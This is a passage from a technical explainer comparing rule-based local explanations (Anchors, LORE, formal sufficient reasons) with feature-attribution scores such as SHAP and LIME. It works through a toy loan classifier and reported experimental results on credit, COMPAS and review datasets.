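Anchors can also expose faults unrelated to fairness. One model answered questions about photographs, and for a picture of a dog it correctly answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the word "What", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture.

A few anchors can describe much of a simple model. In the aLIME experiments, two rules covered 65% of cases for an income model, and two others covered 81% for a model of hospital readmissions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that both models behaved simply over much of their input, which favours rules. They also report that aLIME was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage, but they had to assume a cut-off distance beyond which a reader would stop applying LIME's scores.

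### How LORE finds a rule and its alternatives

An anchor for a refusal shows which conditions were enough for the applicant to be refused, but not what would have to change to reverse the decision. Guidotti and colleagues designed LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) to show both. Like LIME, LORE fits a surrogate model near the case, but its surrogate is a small decision tree.

LORE first creates about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the case *x*, half with the same class as *x* and half with the other. A genetic algorithm produces them. It starts with identical copies of *x*, swaps feature values between pairs of copies, replaces some values at random, and keeps the copies with the highest fitness. After ten rounds, fitness has roughly stopped improving. For neighbours of the same class, the fitness of a copy *z* is

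fitness(*z*) = [*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*)] + (1 − *d*(*x*, *z*)) − [*z* = *x*]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and *d* is a distance between 0 and 1. A copy scores well if it gets the same class as *x* and is close to *x* without being identical. A second run uses the same formula but rewards copies that get the other class. As a result, the neighbours crowd around the boundary where the decision changes. LIME's random copies are more scattered.

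LORE then fits the decision tree to the neighbours and the model's predictions for them. The path *x* follows through the tree, from the first question to the final class, becomes the rule. The branches that end in the other class become counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes to *x*.

In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "25 or under, clerk, income at most 900, therefore refuse". Four branches end in approval. The clerk could reach one with an income above 900 and another by being an employer. The other two require two changes each, such as being over 25 and owning a car, so LORE leaves them out.

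In our loan example, a tree trained on all eight kinds of applicant would split on the guarantor first, then on income, then on the record. For A, the path is "guarantor, therefore approve", and the counterfactual rules show that A would be refused only after losing the guarantor and either the income or the clean record. For B, the path is "no guarantor, steady income, clean record, therefore approve". This rule is true, but its first condition is unnecessary and halves its coverage. The condition is there because the tree happens to split on the guarantor first. The counterfactual rules for B are more useful, since they show that losing either the income or the clean record would lead to a refusal.

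Counterfactual rules can also show that a model's rating depends on race. For a defendant whom a model rates as high-risk, Guidotti and colleagues give the rule "39 or under, African-American, repeat offender". Under the counterfactual rules, the model would have given a lower risk if the person had been over 40 or white. A judge can recognise the rule about race as a sign of bias without comparing precisions.

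### LORE against LIME and Anchors

LORE's rules and counterfactual rules describe the tree exactly, but the tree only approximates the model. So Guidotti and colleagues measured how often the tree at least gives the same class as the model for the case being explained. They tested three kinds of model on three datasets: German credit applications, the census income data, and COMPAS, which contains risk scores for criminal defendants.

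| Model | German credit: LORE / LIME | COMPAS: LORE / LIME | Income: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.82 |
| Neural network | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

LORE is clearly ahead in six of the nine comparisons and clearly behind in one, the neural network on income data. Guidotti and colleagues gave LIME an advantage by trying between two and ten features and reporting its best result. Still, a figure of 0.90 means that in one case in ten, LORE explains a decision the model did not make. Anchors cannot make this error because its rules always give the model's actual class.

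The loan classifier shows how such a failure can arise. LORE's fitness formula gives the highest scores to the closest neighbours and excludes B itself. The closest approved neighbour of B is A, and the closest refused ones are applicants with only an income or only a clean record. If the genetic algorithm kept only these three kinds of applicant, the tree could separate them by guarantor alone and would then wrongly classify B as refused. With more features, there are many more close neighbours, so the problem should usually be milder.

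The suggested changes are less reliable than the rules. When Guidotti and colleagues altered cases as the counterfactual rules required, the model's prediction changed for 78% of the German credit cases and 87% of the COMPAS cases. An applicant who followed the advice could be refused again. Still, a local tree is better than one tree for the whole model. On COMPAS, the global tree was 12 levels deep and gave the right class for 90% of the explained cases, while the local trees averaged under five levels and gave the right class for 94%.

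LORE's main advantage over Anchors is stability. Both methods use random sampling, so they can give different rules for the same case on different runs. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per case and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. LORE scored between 0.69 and 0.87 and beat Anchors in all nine comparisons, though by no more than 0.02 in three of them. The largest gap was for the support vector machine on German credit, where LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors scored 0.32. LORE also had wider coverage throughout, but Guidotti and colleagues concede that Anchors was more precise.

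LORE can choose its own cut-off for a number such as income, whereas Anchors needs someone to divide numbers into ranges beforehand. Guidotti and colleagues also call LORE parameter-free, in contrast to LIME, where the user picks the number of features, and Anchors, where the user picks the precision. This is true only in the sense that someone has already chosen defaults for everything, including the distance formula, the number of neighbours and the rates of swapping and mutation.

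To make LORE more stable, Guidotti and colleagues later developed LOREsa, which builds trees from five separate neighbourhoods and merges the trees into one. *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* compares LOREsa with other methods, averaging results over many datasets and four kinds of model. Lower numbers are better in the last three columns.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Conditions or non-zero scores | Change between similar cases | Change between runs |
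|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.28 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| LORE | 0.49 | 0.99 | 4.9 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| LOREsa | 0.74 | 0.77 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| LIME | – | – | 9.7 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | – | – | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

LORE is more precise than Anchors here, which contradicts the earlier concession, but the first two columns do not rank the methods fairly. The study measured each method's precision and coverage on neighbours that the method itself had generated, and both quantities depend on the distribution, as the loan example showed. LORE's neighbourhoods are also split evenly between the two classes, so a rule that covers three-quarters of one must have many exceptions.

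The stability columns are more informative, and rules do not score best in all of them. All three rule methods gave more consistent explanations for similar cases than LIME or SHAP did. But when the same case was run again, SHAP's explanations changed least and Anchors' changed most. Part of SHAP's advantage comes from its use of one fixed reference case. LOREsa is slow, averaging more than five minutes per explanation, although Guidotti and colleagues did not try to optimise its speed.

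### What a rule offers its reader

Advocates of rules mainly value their clear scope. Readers can tell whether a rule applies to a new case by checking its conditions, without any notion of distance. The model's behavior within that scope is less certain. If 5% of the cases may be exceptions, the rule does not show where they are, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) found overlapping anchors with opposite classes in every setting it tested. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with precision below 1 gives no information about a decision tree of unlimited depth, because such a tree can behave in any way within the permitted exceptions. The anchor is informative if the depth is limited or the precision is exactly 1. The theorem concerns the worst case, which real models seldom resemble, but an ordinary anchor cannot rule it out.

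Rules also require no arithmetic. To apply LIME's scores to a new case, a reader has to add up the weights of the features present and compare the sum with a threshold. In an example Guidotti and colleagues give from the German credit data, a loan lasting at most 12 months has a weight of 0.11 towards class 0. A longer loan would therefore have made class 0 less likely by 0.11 on average, an interpretation they call "not very easy" to follow. The anchor for the same applicant has two conditions, a credit history of "critical account" and a duration of up to 18 months. It seems plausible that most people would find the anchor easier, and the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment did answer faster with anchors. Guidotti and colleagues left testing LORE on people to future work.

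A rule can also capture interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination. "Not" and "bad" together make a review positive, although neither word does so alone. Likewise, B's anchor captures the combination of income and clean record that the equal-weight surrogate missed. However, anchors and LORE's rules join conditions only with "and", so they cannot express that A had two separate grounds for approval. They also handle comparisons between features badly. Explaining a lender's model that refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their income would take a long series of rules with different cut-offs.

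Pedreschi and colleagues propose richer rules for this purpose, such as "credit balance plus savings below 200, therefore refuse". They argue that explanations should be as close as possible to the language in which people reason, which they take to be logic. Rules also have the practical benefit that a computer can reason with them. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about a decision tree when the user gives only some of the facts. Its example is a tree that classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Given only a room temperature of −10, the tool can deduce that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A loan applicant could similarly ask which incomes would lead to approval if nothing else changed. For a black box, the accuracy of the answers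 depends on how closely the tree imitates it.

Finally, one can merge the rules for many cases into a description of the whole model. Pedreschi and colleagues explained each case in the COMPAS data separately, then repeatedly combined the two most similar rules into a more general one. They stopped at the best balance between the number of rules and their agreement with the model. This reduced about 600 LORE rules to about 50, which imitated the model about as well as the full set. They describe the result as preliminary, and 50 rules are still a lot to read. But each rule has a stated scope, so an auditor can look up which ones apply to a particular defendant.

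## The case for rules that are proved to hold

A rule found by sampling can have exceptions that the sample missed. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* generated anchors for the held-out validation cases in three datasets and compared every pair that predicted opposite classes. Depending on the data and the model, between 0.25% and 9.38% of these pairs overlapped, meaning one person could satisfy both rules. The model gives only one class to each person, so one of the two rules must be wrong for that person.

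Darwiche, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and others who work on formal explainability want proof that a rule has no exceptions. The proof has to come from the model's own logic, because querying the model can't rule out exceptions among the cases nobody queried.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of the case's feature values that forces the class whatever the other features are, and that contains nothing superfluous. In symbols, a set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for the case *x* if

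*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every *z* that agrees with *x* on *S*

and no smaller set inside *S* has this property. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, credit the term to Darwiche and Hirth. The same sets also go by the names "prime-implicant explanation" and "abductive explanation", which *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) traces to two independent lines of work.

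The loan classifier approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor. Applicant A, who has all three, has two sufficient reasons: the guarantor alone, and the income with the clean record. Applicant B, who lacks the guarantor, has only the second. An applicant's sufficient reasons depend on the model and the applicant but not on who else applies for loans, whereas A's anchor changed when guarantors became rare. A sufficient reason contains nothing superfluous, but it need not be the shortest one available. The income and the record count as a sufficient reason for A even though the guarantor alone is shorter.

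### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in *x* and goes through the features one at a time:

1. Free one feature, so that it may take any value.
2. Ask a solver for a counterexample, meaning a case that agrees with *x* on all the features still fixed but gets another class.
3. If there is no counterexample, leave the feature free. If there is one, fix the feature again.

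The features still fixed at the end form a sufficient reason. One pass is enough, because a counterexample found early remains a counterexample when we free more features.

A solver is a program that either finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist. In *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) show how to write boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, as such a list. Each path through a tree becomes a condition, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree outputs 1". The model predicts the positive class if the outputs of all the trees add up to zero or more. To test whether a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction, one adds the condition that the sum falls on the other side of zero. If the solver proves that no values satisfy all the conditions, then no input with those fixed features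 gets a different prediction.

For applicant A, the result depends on the order of deletion. If we free the income first, the clean record and the guarantor are still fixed, so the model must approve and the income stays free. We then free the record, which also stays free because the guarantor still forces an approval. When we free the guarantor too, the solver finds an applicant with none of the three, whom the model refuses, so the guarantor must stay fixed and the sufficient reason is "guarantor".

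If we free the guarantor first, the income and the record still force an approval, so we drop the guarantor from the explanation. We can't then drop either of the other two, and the result is "steady income and clean record". Of the six possible orders, four give the guarantor as the reason and two give the income and the record. A lender who wanted to keep guarantors out of its explanations would only need to test that feature first, and the explanation would still be provably correct.

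Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the order in which features are tested also affects the length of the reason and the time needed to find it. A good order would test unimportant features first, but identifying those features is the purpose of the explanation.

Another option is to list all the sufficient reasons, which can be derived from the contrastive explanations. These are minimal sets of features whose change can alter the class. For A they are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, record}. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Each list can also be derived from the other, so complete answers to "why?" and "what would have to change?" contain the same information.

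The proof covers only the predicted class, and the model may be far less confident about other cases that satisfy the rule. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) describes a small boosted-tree model that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the trees' outputs add up to −0.407, so the model predicts that he earns less than $50,000. His education and hours are a sufficient reason for this prediction, but the sum can be as high as −0.001 for other people who share them. Under the usual conversion to a probability, the model is 60% confident in its prediction for him but could be barely above 50% confident for someone else.

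Chagas and colleagues extend the deletion test so that a case also counts as a counterexample if the classifier gives it the right class but with too little confidence. In their experiments on boosted trees, this raised the guaranteed confidence but made the reasons slightly longer.

### The logical criticism of SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. B's missing guarantor is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is −0.208. They consider such scores misleading because an irrelevant feature is never needed to keep the decision or to change it. B can lose the loan by losing the income or the clean record, and getting a guarantor would make no difference. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a reader may take the sign of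 such a score as a hint about how to change the prediction, even though the feature plays no part in changing it.

B's scores are a mild case, since the two relevant features still have larger ones. To find out how bad the scores can get, Marques-Silva and Huang computed exact SHAP values for every case of every classifier with four yes-or-no features and two classes, except the two that always give the same answer. This covered 65,534 classifiers with 16 cases each.

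| Problem | Classifiers with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a score of exactly zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The middle column makes the serious problems look more common than they are, because it counts a classifier if even one of its 16 cases is bad. Most of these classifiers are also arbitrary patterns that nobody would train. However, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, also found the second problem in two published decision trees. It affected 151 of the 768 possible cases for a medical diagnosis tree and 82 of 486 for a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. In one medical case, the absence of petechiae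 (small spots of bleeding under the skin) scored −0.143 although it was in no sufficient reason, while two features that were each in a sufficient reason scored only 0.045.

A defender of SHAP could reply that it measures a feature's average effect against a base value, not whether the decision logically requires that feature. B's missing guarantor lowers the expected output in four of the six orders in which the features can be revealed. Someone who knows only that an applicant has no guarantor should expect a refusal, and the score of −0.208 correctly reflects this.

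Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that the two approaches may measure different things. They answer that they cannot see what a score could mean if a decisive feature can get zero and a useless one the highest score. They also quote the claim, from an early paper in favour of Shapley values, that any feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero.

The reply seems right for B. Shapley's rule guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the average output, whatever else we know, and the missing guarantor does change it. The mathematics is sound, but the plain-language description overstated the guarantee.

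A score of zero for a decisive feature is harder to defend. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) construct a model with two yes-or-no features and a numerical output. With one choice of its constants, the model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is present. If the first feature is absent, it outputs 2 when the second is present and −2 when it is not. When both features are present, the first alone guarantees the output of 1, but its SHAP value is 0, while the second feature's is 0.5.

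The zero comes from two contributions that cancel. If we learn about the first feature before the second, the expected output rises from the average of 0.5 to 1. If we already know that the second feature is present, learning about the first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1. A reader who sees a zero will conclude that the first feature did not matter, which is false here, although an advocate of SHAP can say that zero is the correct average of two real contributions. The example is artificial, so it shows that this can happen, not that it often does.

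### Scores built from sufficient reasons

One can also turn sufficient reasons into scores. Yu and colleagues define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of sufficient reasons that contain it:

FFA(*i*) = (number of sufficient reasons containing *i*) / (number of sufficient reasons)

For applicant A, each of the three features is in one of the two reasons, so each gets 0.5. For B, the income and the record get 1 and the missing guarantor gets 0. The salesman has a second sufficient reason, his education and marital status. Education is in both reasons and gets 1, while hours and marital status get 0.5 each. Yu and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP both gave a non-zero score to a fourth feature, his family relationship, which is in neither reason.

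A percentage of reasons is easy to explain to a layperson. But A's three equal scores don't show that the guarantor is sufficient alone, while the income and the record are sufficient only together. A weighted version corrects this by dividing each reason's weight equally among its features. According to *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023), both versions match existing indices of voting power, where a sufficient reason corresponds to a winning coalition.

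Members of the same school have also repaired SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute its faults to the use of average outputs and keep Shapley's rule for dividing the credit. In the version that Marques-Silva and colleagues use, a set of known features has value 1 if it forces the class and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it makes the class certain. For A, the guarantor does this in four of the six orders.

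| Score | A: income and record | A: guarantor | B: income and record | B: no guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.083 each | 0.208 | 0.292 each | −0.208 |
| Formal feature attribution | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 1 each | 0 |
| Weighted version | 0.25 each | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 0 |
| Repaired SHAP | 0.167 each | 0.667 | 0.5 each | 0 |

None of the last three scores can be negative, so they cannot show that the missing guarantor counted against B. They also don't measure how far a feature moved a probability. A lender who wants to know either still needs something like the original SHAP.

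Formal feature attribution depends on how the data is divided into columns, although *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls it an unbiased measure of influence. Suppose the lender's file has two columns, "steady income" and "regular salary", that always agree, and the model accepts either. Applicant A then has three sufficient reasons instead of two, and the guarantor's score drops from a half to a third, although every real applicant gets the same decision as before.

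Computing exact scores requires the complete list of reasons, which can be very long. Even deciding whether a feature's score is above zero can be harder than finding a single reason. Yu and colleagues therefore stop the search early and estimate the scores from the reasons found so far. They search for contrastive explanations and collect sufficient reasons as a by-product, because in their experience a search accumulates its by-products sooner than its targets.

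### What the proofs cost

A solver needs the complete model, so these methods cannot explain a black box in the sense of a hidden model that an applicant or outside investigator can only query. One could prove a rule about a surrogate, but Boumazouza and colleagues note that the guarantee may not hold for the original.

Marques-Silva and colleagues concede that solvers are unlikely to handle the many checks that their repaired SHAP needs on large models. They instead check a sample of cases, and accept a set of features as sufficient if every sampled case that matches the explained case on those features also has the same class. This is fast and doesn't require access to the model, but it misses exceptions outside the sample, which was also the complaint about Anchors.

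How hard it is to find a reason depends on the type of model. Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise the results for the shortest sufficient reason. An algorithm can find it quickly for a weighted sum. For a decision tree the problem is NP-hard, so every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case, and for neural networks it is harder still. The deletion algorithm finds a reason with nothing superfluous, though not necessarily the shortest one, and it can do this quickly for a decision tree. The task remains hard for random forests and neural networks, because each search for a counterexample may take a long time.

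The reasons can also be too long to read, because a solver considers every combination of values, including those that never occur. If every real applicant with a clean record also had a steady income, the clean record alone would be enough for B in practice. The solver would still include the income in the reason, because it also considers imaginary applicants with a clean record and no steady income. Users can give the solver such facts as extra conditions. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that leaving them out can also produce a huge number of redundant reasons.

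Tests on images show both the progress and the limits. Boumazouza and colleagues tested their method, FAME, on small networks that classify handwritten digits or traffic signs. FAME calculates a bound on how much a group of pixels could change the output, and if the bound is low enough, it removes the whole group from the explanation at once. An older method, VeriX+, then removes any remaining pixels it can. The averages below compare this combination with VeriX+ alone.

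| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | With FAME: pixels | With FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 224 | 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 114 | 34 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 138 |

Even the shortest of these reasons fixes about a seventh of a digit image's 784 pixels. The guarantee is also weaker than the definition of a sufficient reason requires, because it only covers changes to each freed pixel of up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) instead describes the deletion algorithm for neural networks as letting each freed feature take any permitted value.

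Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, using small colour photographs. Less common designs can be much slower to explain. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units send on-or-off signals over time, reports that one kind of solver took hours per explanation, so another was used. All these networks are far smaller than the 8-billion-parameter language model to which researchers have already applied Anchors. A lender's boosted trees with a couple of dozen features are a much more promising case for formal explanations.

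### Reasons that hold with high probability

Allowing a few exceptions can make a reason far shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a model that adds up 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The model outputs "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. For a case with every feature present, any sufficient reason must contain the first feature and 250 of the others. But if coin flips decide the others, about 500 of them will be present, so the first feature alone gives a "yes" with probability above 0.999999.

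A set of features is a δ-sufficient reason if a random case that agrees with *x* on those features gets the same class as *x* with probability at least δ. This is the precision condition of an anchor when every combination of the remaining features is equally likely. For A, "steady income" is a 0.75-sufficient reason. Unlike exact reasons, δ-sufficient reasons depend on a distribution.

It also makes the search harder. Deleting features one at a time works for exact reasons because fixing another feature never breaks a guarantee, but fixing another feature can lower a probability. For B, "steady income" has a precision of 0.75, and adding "no guarantor" lowers it to 0.5, so testing one feature at a time is no longer reliable. Even for a decision tree, no fast algorithm can find a δ-sufficient reason with no superfluous features unless P = NP, although finding an exact one is easy. Approximating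 the length of the shortest δ-sufficient reason is also hard.

Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore relax the problem again. They argue that a bank's customer would not care whether an explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%. Their algorithm picks a target probability at random from a narrow range around δ and looks for the shortest reason that reaches it.

For a weighted sum, an efficient algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the class the model gave, since the best reason with *k* features always consists of the top *k*. In one example, fixing the top feature gives a probability of 1/2, fixing the top two gives 7/8 and fixing the top three gives certainty. With many features, the algorithm estimates these probabilities from random cases and finds the right *k* by binary search. The estimates would fail only if a true probability lay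 almost exactly at the target, and choosing the target at random makes that unlikely.

This is the first type of model with such a result, but it is also the type that people can most easily read without help. The extra relaxation does not solve the problem for decision trees. Under a standard assumption about how hard logical problems are, any fast algorithm will sometimes return reasons many times longer than necessary, for both decision trees and neural networks.

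## Whether rules and scores name the same features

A rule and a list of scores can name different features for the same decision even when both are correct. The loan classifier approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor. Applicant A has all three features, and applicant B lacks only the guarantor. Anchors and SHAP explain the two approvals as follows:

| Applicant | Rule | SHAP scores |
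|---|---|---|
| A | guarantor, therefore approve | income +0.083, record +0.083, guarantor +0.208 |
| B | steady income and clean record, therefore approve | income +0.292, record +0.292, no guarantor −0.208 |

### What a reader may infer

| Question | Rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which features? | A: the guarantor. B: income and record | All three, for both applicants |
| Which direction? | Only that the conditions together are enough for approval | B's missing guarantor counted against approval, everything else for it |
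| How much? | No answer | The sizes above, relative to the average applicant |
| Where does it apply? | To every applicant who meets the conditions | To this applicant only |
| What if a feature outside the rule changes? | The class stays the same | No answer, since a score does not show whether a change would alter the class |

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls explanation by rules "feature selection" and explanation by scores "feature attribution". Rules do not give each feature a score, so Sarpong and Commey include Anchors, a rule-based method, in their taxonomy of additive methods only as a boundary case.

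The model uses the income and the clean record even though A's rule omits them. If a second lender approved everyone with a guarantor and nobody else, A's rule would be the same, but the scores would be 0.5 for the guarantor and 0 for the other two, so only the scores would distinguish the two lenders.

Scores can hide differences too. Suppose a third lender approves anyone with at least two of the three features, and a fourth has the unrealistic policy of approving anyone with exactly one or all three. Both lenders approve half of the eight kinds of applicant and treat the three features alike, so A's scores are 0.167 for each feature at both. Yet A could lose any one feature and still get the loan at the third lender, but not at the fourth. The rules show this difference, because A's rule needs two conditions at the third lender and three at the fourth.

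The two explanations for B seem to contradict each other about the guarantor because the rule describes only the case where we already know both the income and the record, while the score of −0.208 is an average over every order of revealing the features.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, using a made-up model that rates film reviews. The model outputs 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9. The smallest set of words that preserves this output is "very" and "good". The Shapley scores are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". The smallest set leaves out "nice", but "nice" scores about three times as high as "very" because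 the model still outputs 0.7 for "nice" when "good" is missing.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that there can be more than one correct list of important features. This seems right, since the lists differ even though nobody could dispute how their model works. It also means that a researcher cannot fairly judge one kind of explanation by the list the other kind produces.

Sometimes neither list is adequate. In another example from Camburu and colleagues, a model adds up ratings for a beer's appearance (+1), smell (+0.6) and taste (−0.6). The smallest sufficient set contains only the words about appearance, because smell and taste cancel out. The Shapley scores include all three aspects, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" gets 0.03, although the model weighs the aspects equally. Camburu and colleagues argue that someone with both explanations could work out the cancellation, but that seems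 optimistic for a reader who does not already know the model.

### Two summaries of the same precisions

The rule and the scores for B come from the same numbers. SHAP starts from the model's average output when we know only some of the features. If "approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, this average is also the precision of the rule that predicts "approve" from those features. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any model with two classes. For example, 0.75 is both the average output for B when we know only the steady income and the precision of "steady income, therefore approve".

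Anchors searches these precisions for one set of conditions with high enough precision. SHAP averages how much each condition raises the precision across every order in which the conditions can be added. The two explanations of B therefore differ even though both describe the same model behaviour. On real data, the precisions match only if both methods draw their altered cases from the same distribution.

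Watson and colleagues prefer to look at particular sets of features, because an average also includes many sets that come nowhere near guaranteeing the class. Their method, LENS, lists every minimal set that passes a chosen precision. It also reports what share of the cases with that class the list covers:

necessity(*R*) = P( *z* satisfies *R* | *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) )

The loan classifier approves five kinds of applicant. "Guarantor" covers four of them, "steady income and clean record" covers two, and together they cover all five. The main weakness of A's anchor is that it doesn't indicate that a second correct rule exists. A lender who gave A both rules would avoid this. Only one rule is available for B, and its necessity is 2/5, so most approvals happen for some other reason.

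A list of every sufficient explanation for a decision soon becomes too long to read. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) therefore report how often each feature occurs in the list, much as formal feature attribution does.

### Explaining a number or a class

Scores usually explain the probability a model outputs, while rules explain the class it assigns, and this difference alone can make them name different features. Suppose a lender's model estimates a 30% chance of repayment for applicants without a guarantor, 90% for those with a guarantor but no steady income, and 95% for those with both. The lender approves anyone above 50%. For an applicant with both, the rule is "if the applicant has a guarantor, approve". If half of all applicants have each feature, independently, the SHAP scores are 0.319 for the guarantor and 0.019 for the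 income. The income gets a score because it raises the estimate, but the rule omits it because it never changes the class.

If we compute the scores from the class instead, income gets a score of 0 and the difference disappears. Any comparison of methods therefore has to use them to explain the same output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explicitly requires this, because otherwise two explanations may differ only because they explain different things.

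We can also make the rule explain the number. Amoukou and Brunel call a set of features *S* sufficient for an output *y* if

P( (*Y* − *y*)² ≤ *t* | the features in *S* keep their values ) ≥ π

where *Y* is the output for a random case, *t* sets how far it may stray from *y*, and π is the required probability. Suppose we want the estimate to stay within two percentage points of 95%. The guarantor alone achieves this only half the time, so the rule must add the steady income.

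Which output to explain depends on who wants the explanation. Watson and colleagues think that a loan applicant probably cares more about why her credit score is below some threshold, such as 700, than about its exact value. A lender who uses the estimated score to set interest rates would care about the exact value. For A and B, however, both explanations already concern the class, so the choice of output cannot be the only reason they disagree.

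### Anchors and LIME on reviews

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested Anchors and LIME on text classifiers simple enough that the right answer was known. They note that both methods highlight some of the words in a review, so a user may expect them to highlight roughly the same ones.

One of their classifiers calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good", which is the same structure as the loan classifier. For a review with all three words, LIME gave equal positive weights to "not" and "bad", a higher weight to "good" and almost nothing to the rest. Anchors returned only "good", the shortest sufficient rule. It also returned "good" for a classifier that checked only for that word, so its explanations did not distinguish the two classifiers. In another test, a logistic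 model had a weight of +5 for "good" and −1 for "love". LIME scored both words, and Anchors again returned only "good".

These results follow from what a rule is, but another result shows a defect in Anchors. A third classifier requires both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors usually returned both words, but after Lopardo and Garreau added a fifth "very", it usually returned only "good".

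Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, trace this to how the Anchors software alters text. By default, it gives each occurrence of a word outside the rule an independent 1/2 chance of being replaced with a placeholder. With four copies of "very", all of them are replaced in 1 of 16 altered reviews, so the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75% and fails the 95% threshold. With five copies, all are replaced in only 1 of 32, so the precision rises to 96.9% and the rule passes, even though the classifier would reject "Food is good". LIME removes all occurrences of a word together. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that its weights for such a classifier do not depend on how often each word occurs.

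Lopardo and Garreau also measured agreement on real reviews. They trained logistic models, in which each word makes a known contribution to the total. For an anchor of *N* words, they separately compared the anchor and LIME's top *N* words with the *N* words that contributed most. For each comparison, their index is the number of words the two sets share divided by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, averaged over reviews, so 1 means a perfect match.

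| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: index | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Anchors: index | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LIME: seconds per review | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Anchors: seconds per review | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

Anchors was as fast as LIME on the restaurant reviews but far slower on IMDB's film reviews.

### Whether the index is fair to rules

The index favours LIME in two ways. It scores each method against a ranking of features by importance, which LIME is designed to produce and Anchors is not. The classifiers are also weighted sums with a threshold, and LIME approximates them with a weighted sum.

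Suppose a review contains three words that contribute 5, 4 and 3, and any one of them is enough to keep the prediction positive, so each is a valid one-word anchor. If Anchors returns the third word, the index is 0, even though that rule is as short and reliable as the one that would have scored 1. The index values for Anchors vary widely between reviews, with standard deviations of 0.35 to 0.44, as we would expect if many reviews score close to 0 or 1.

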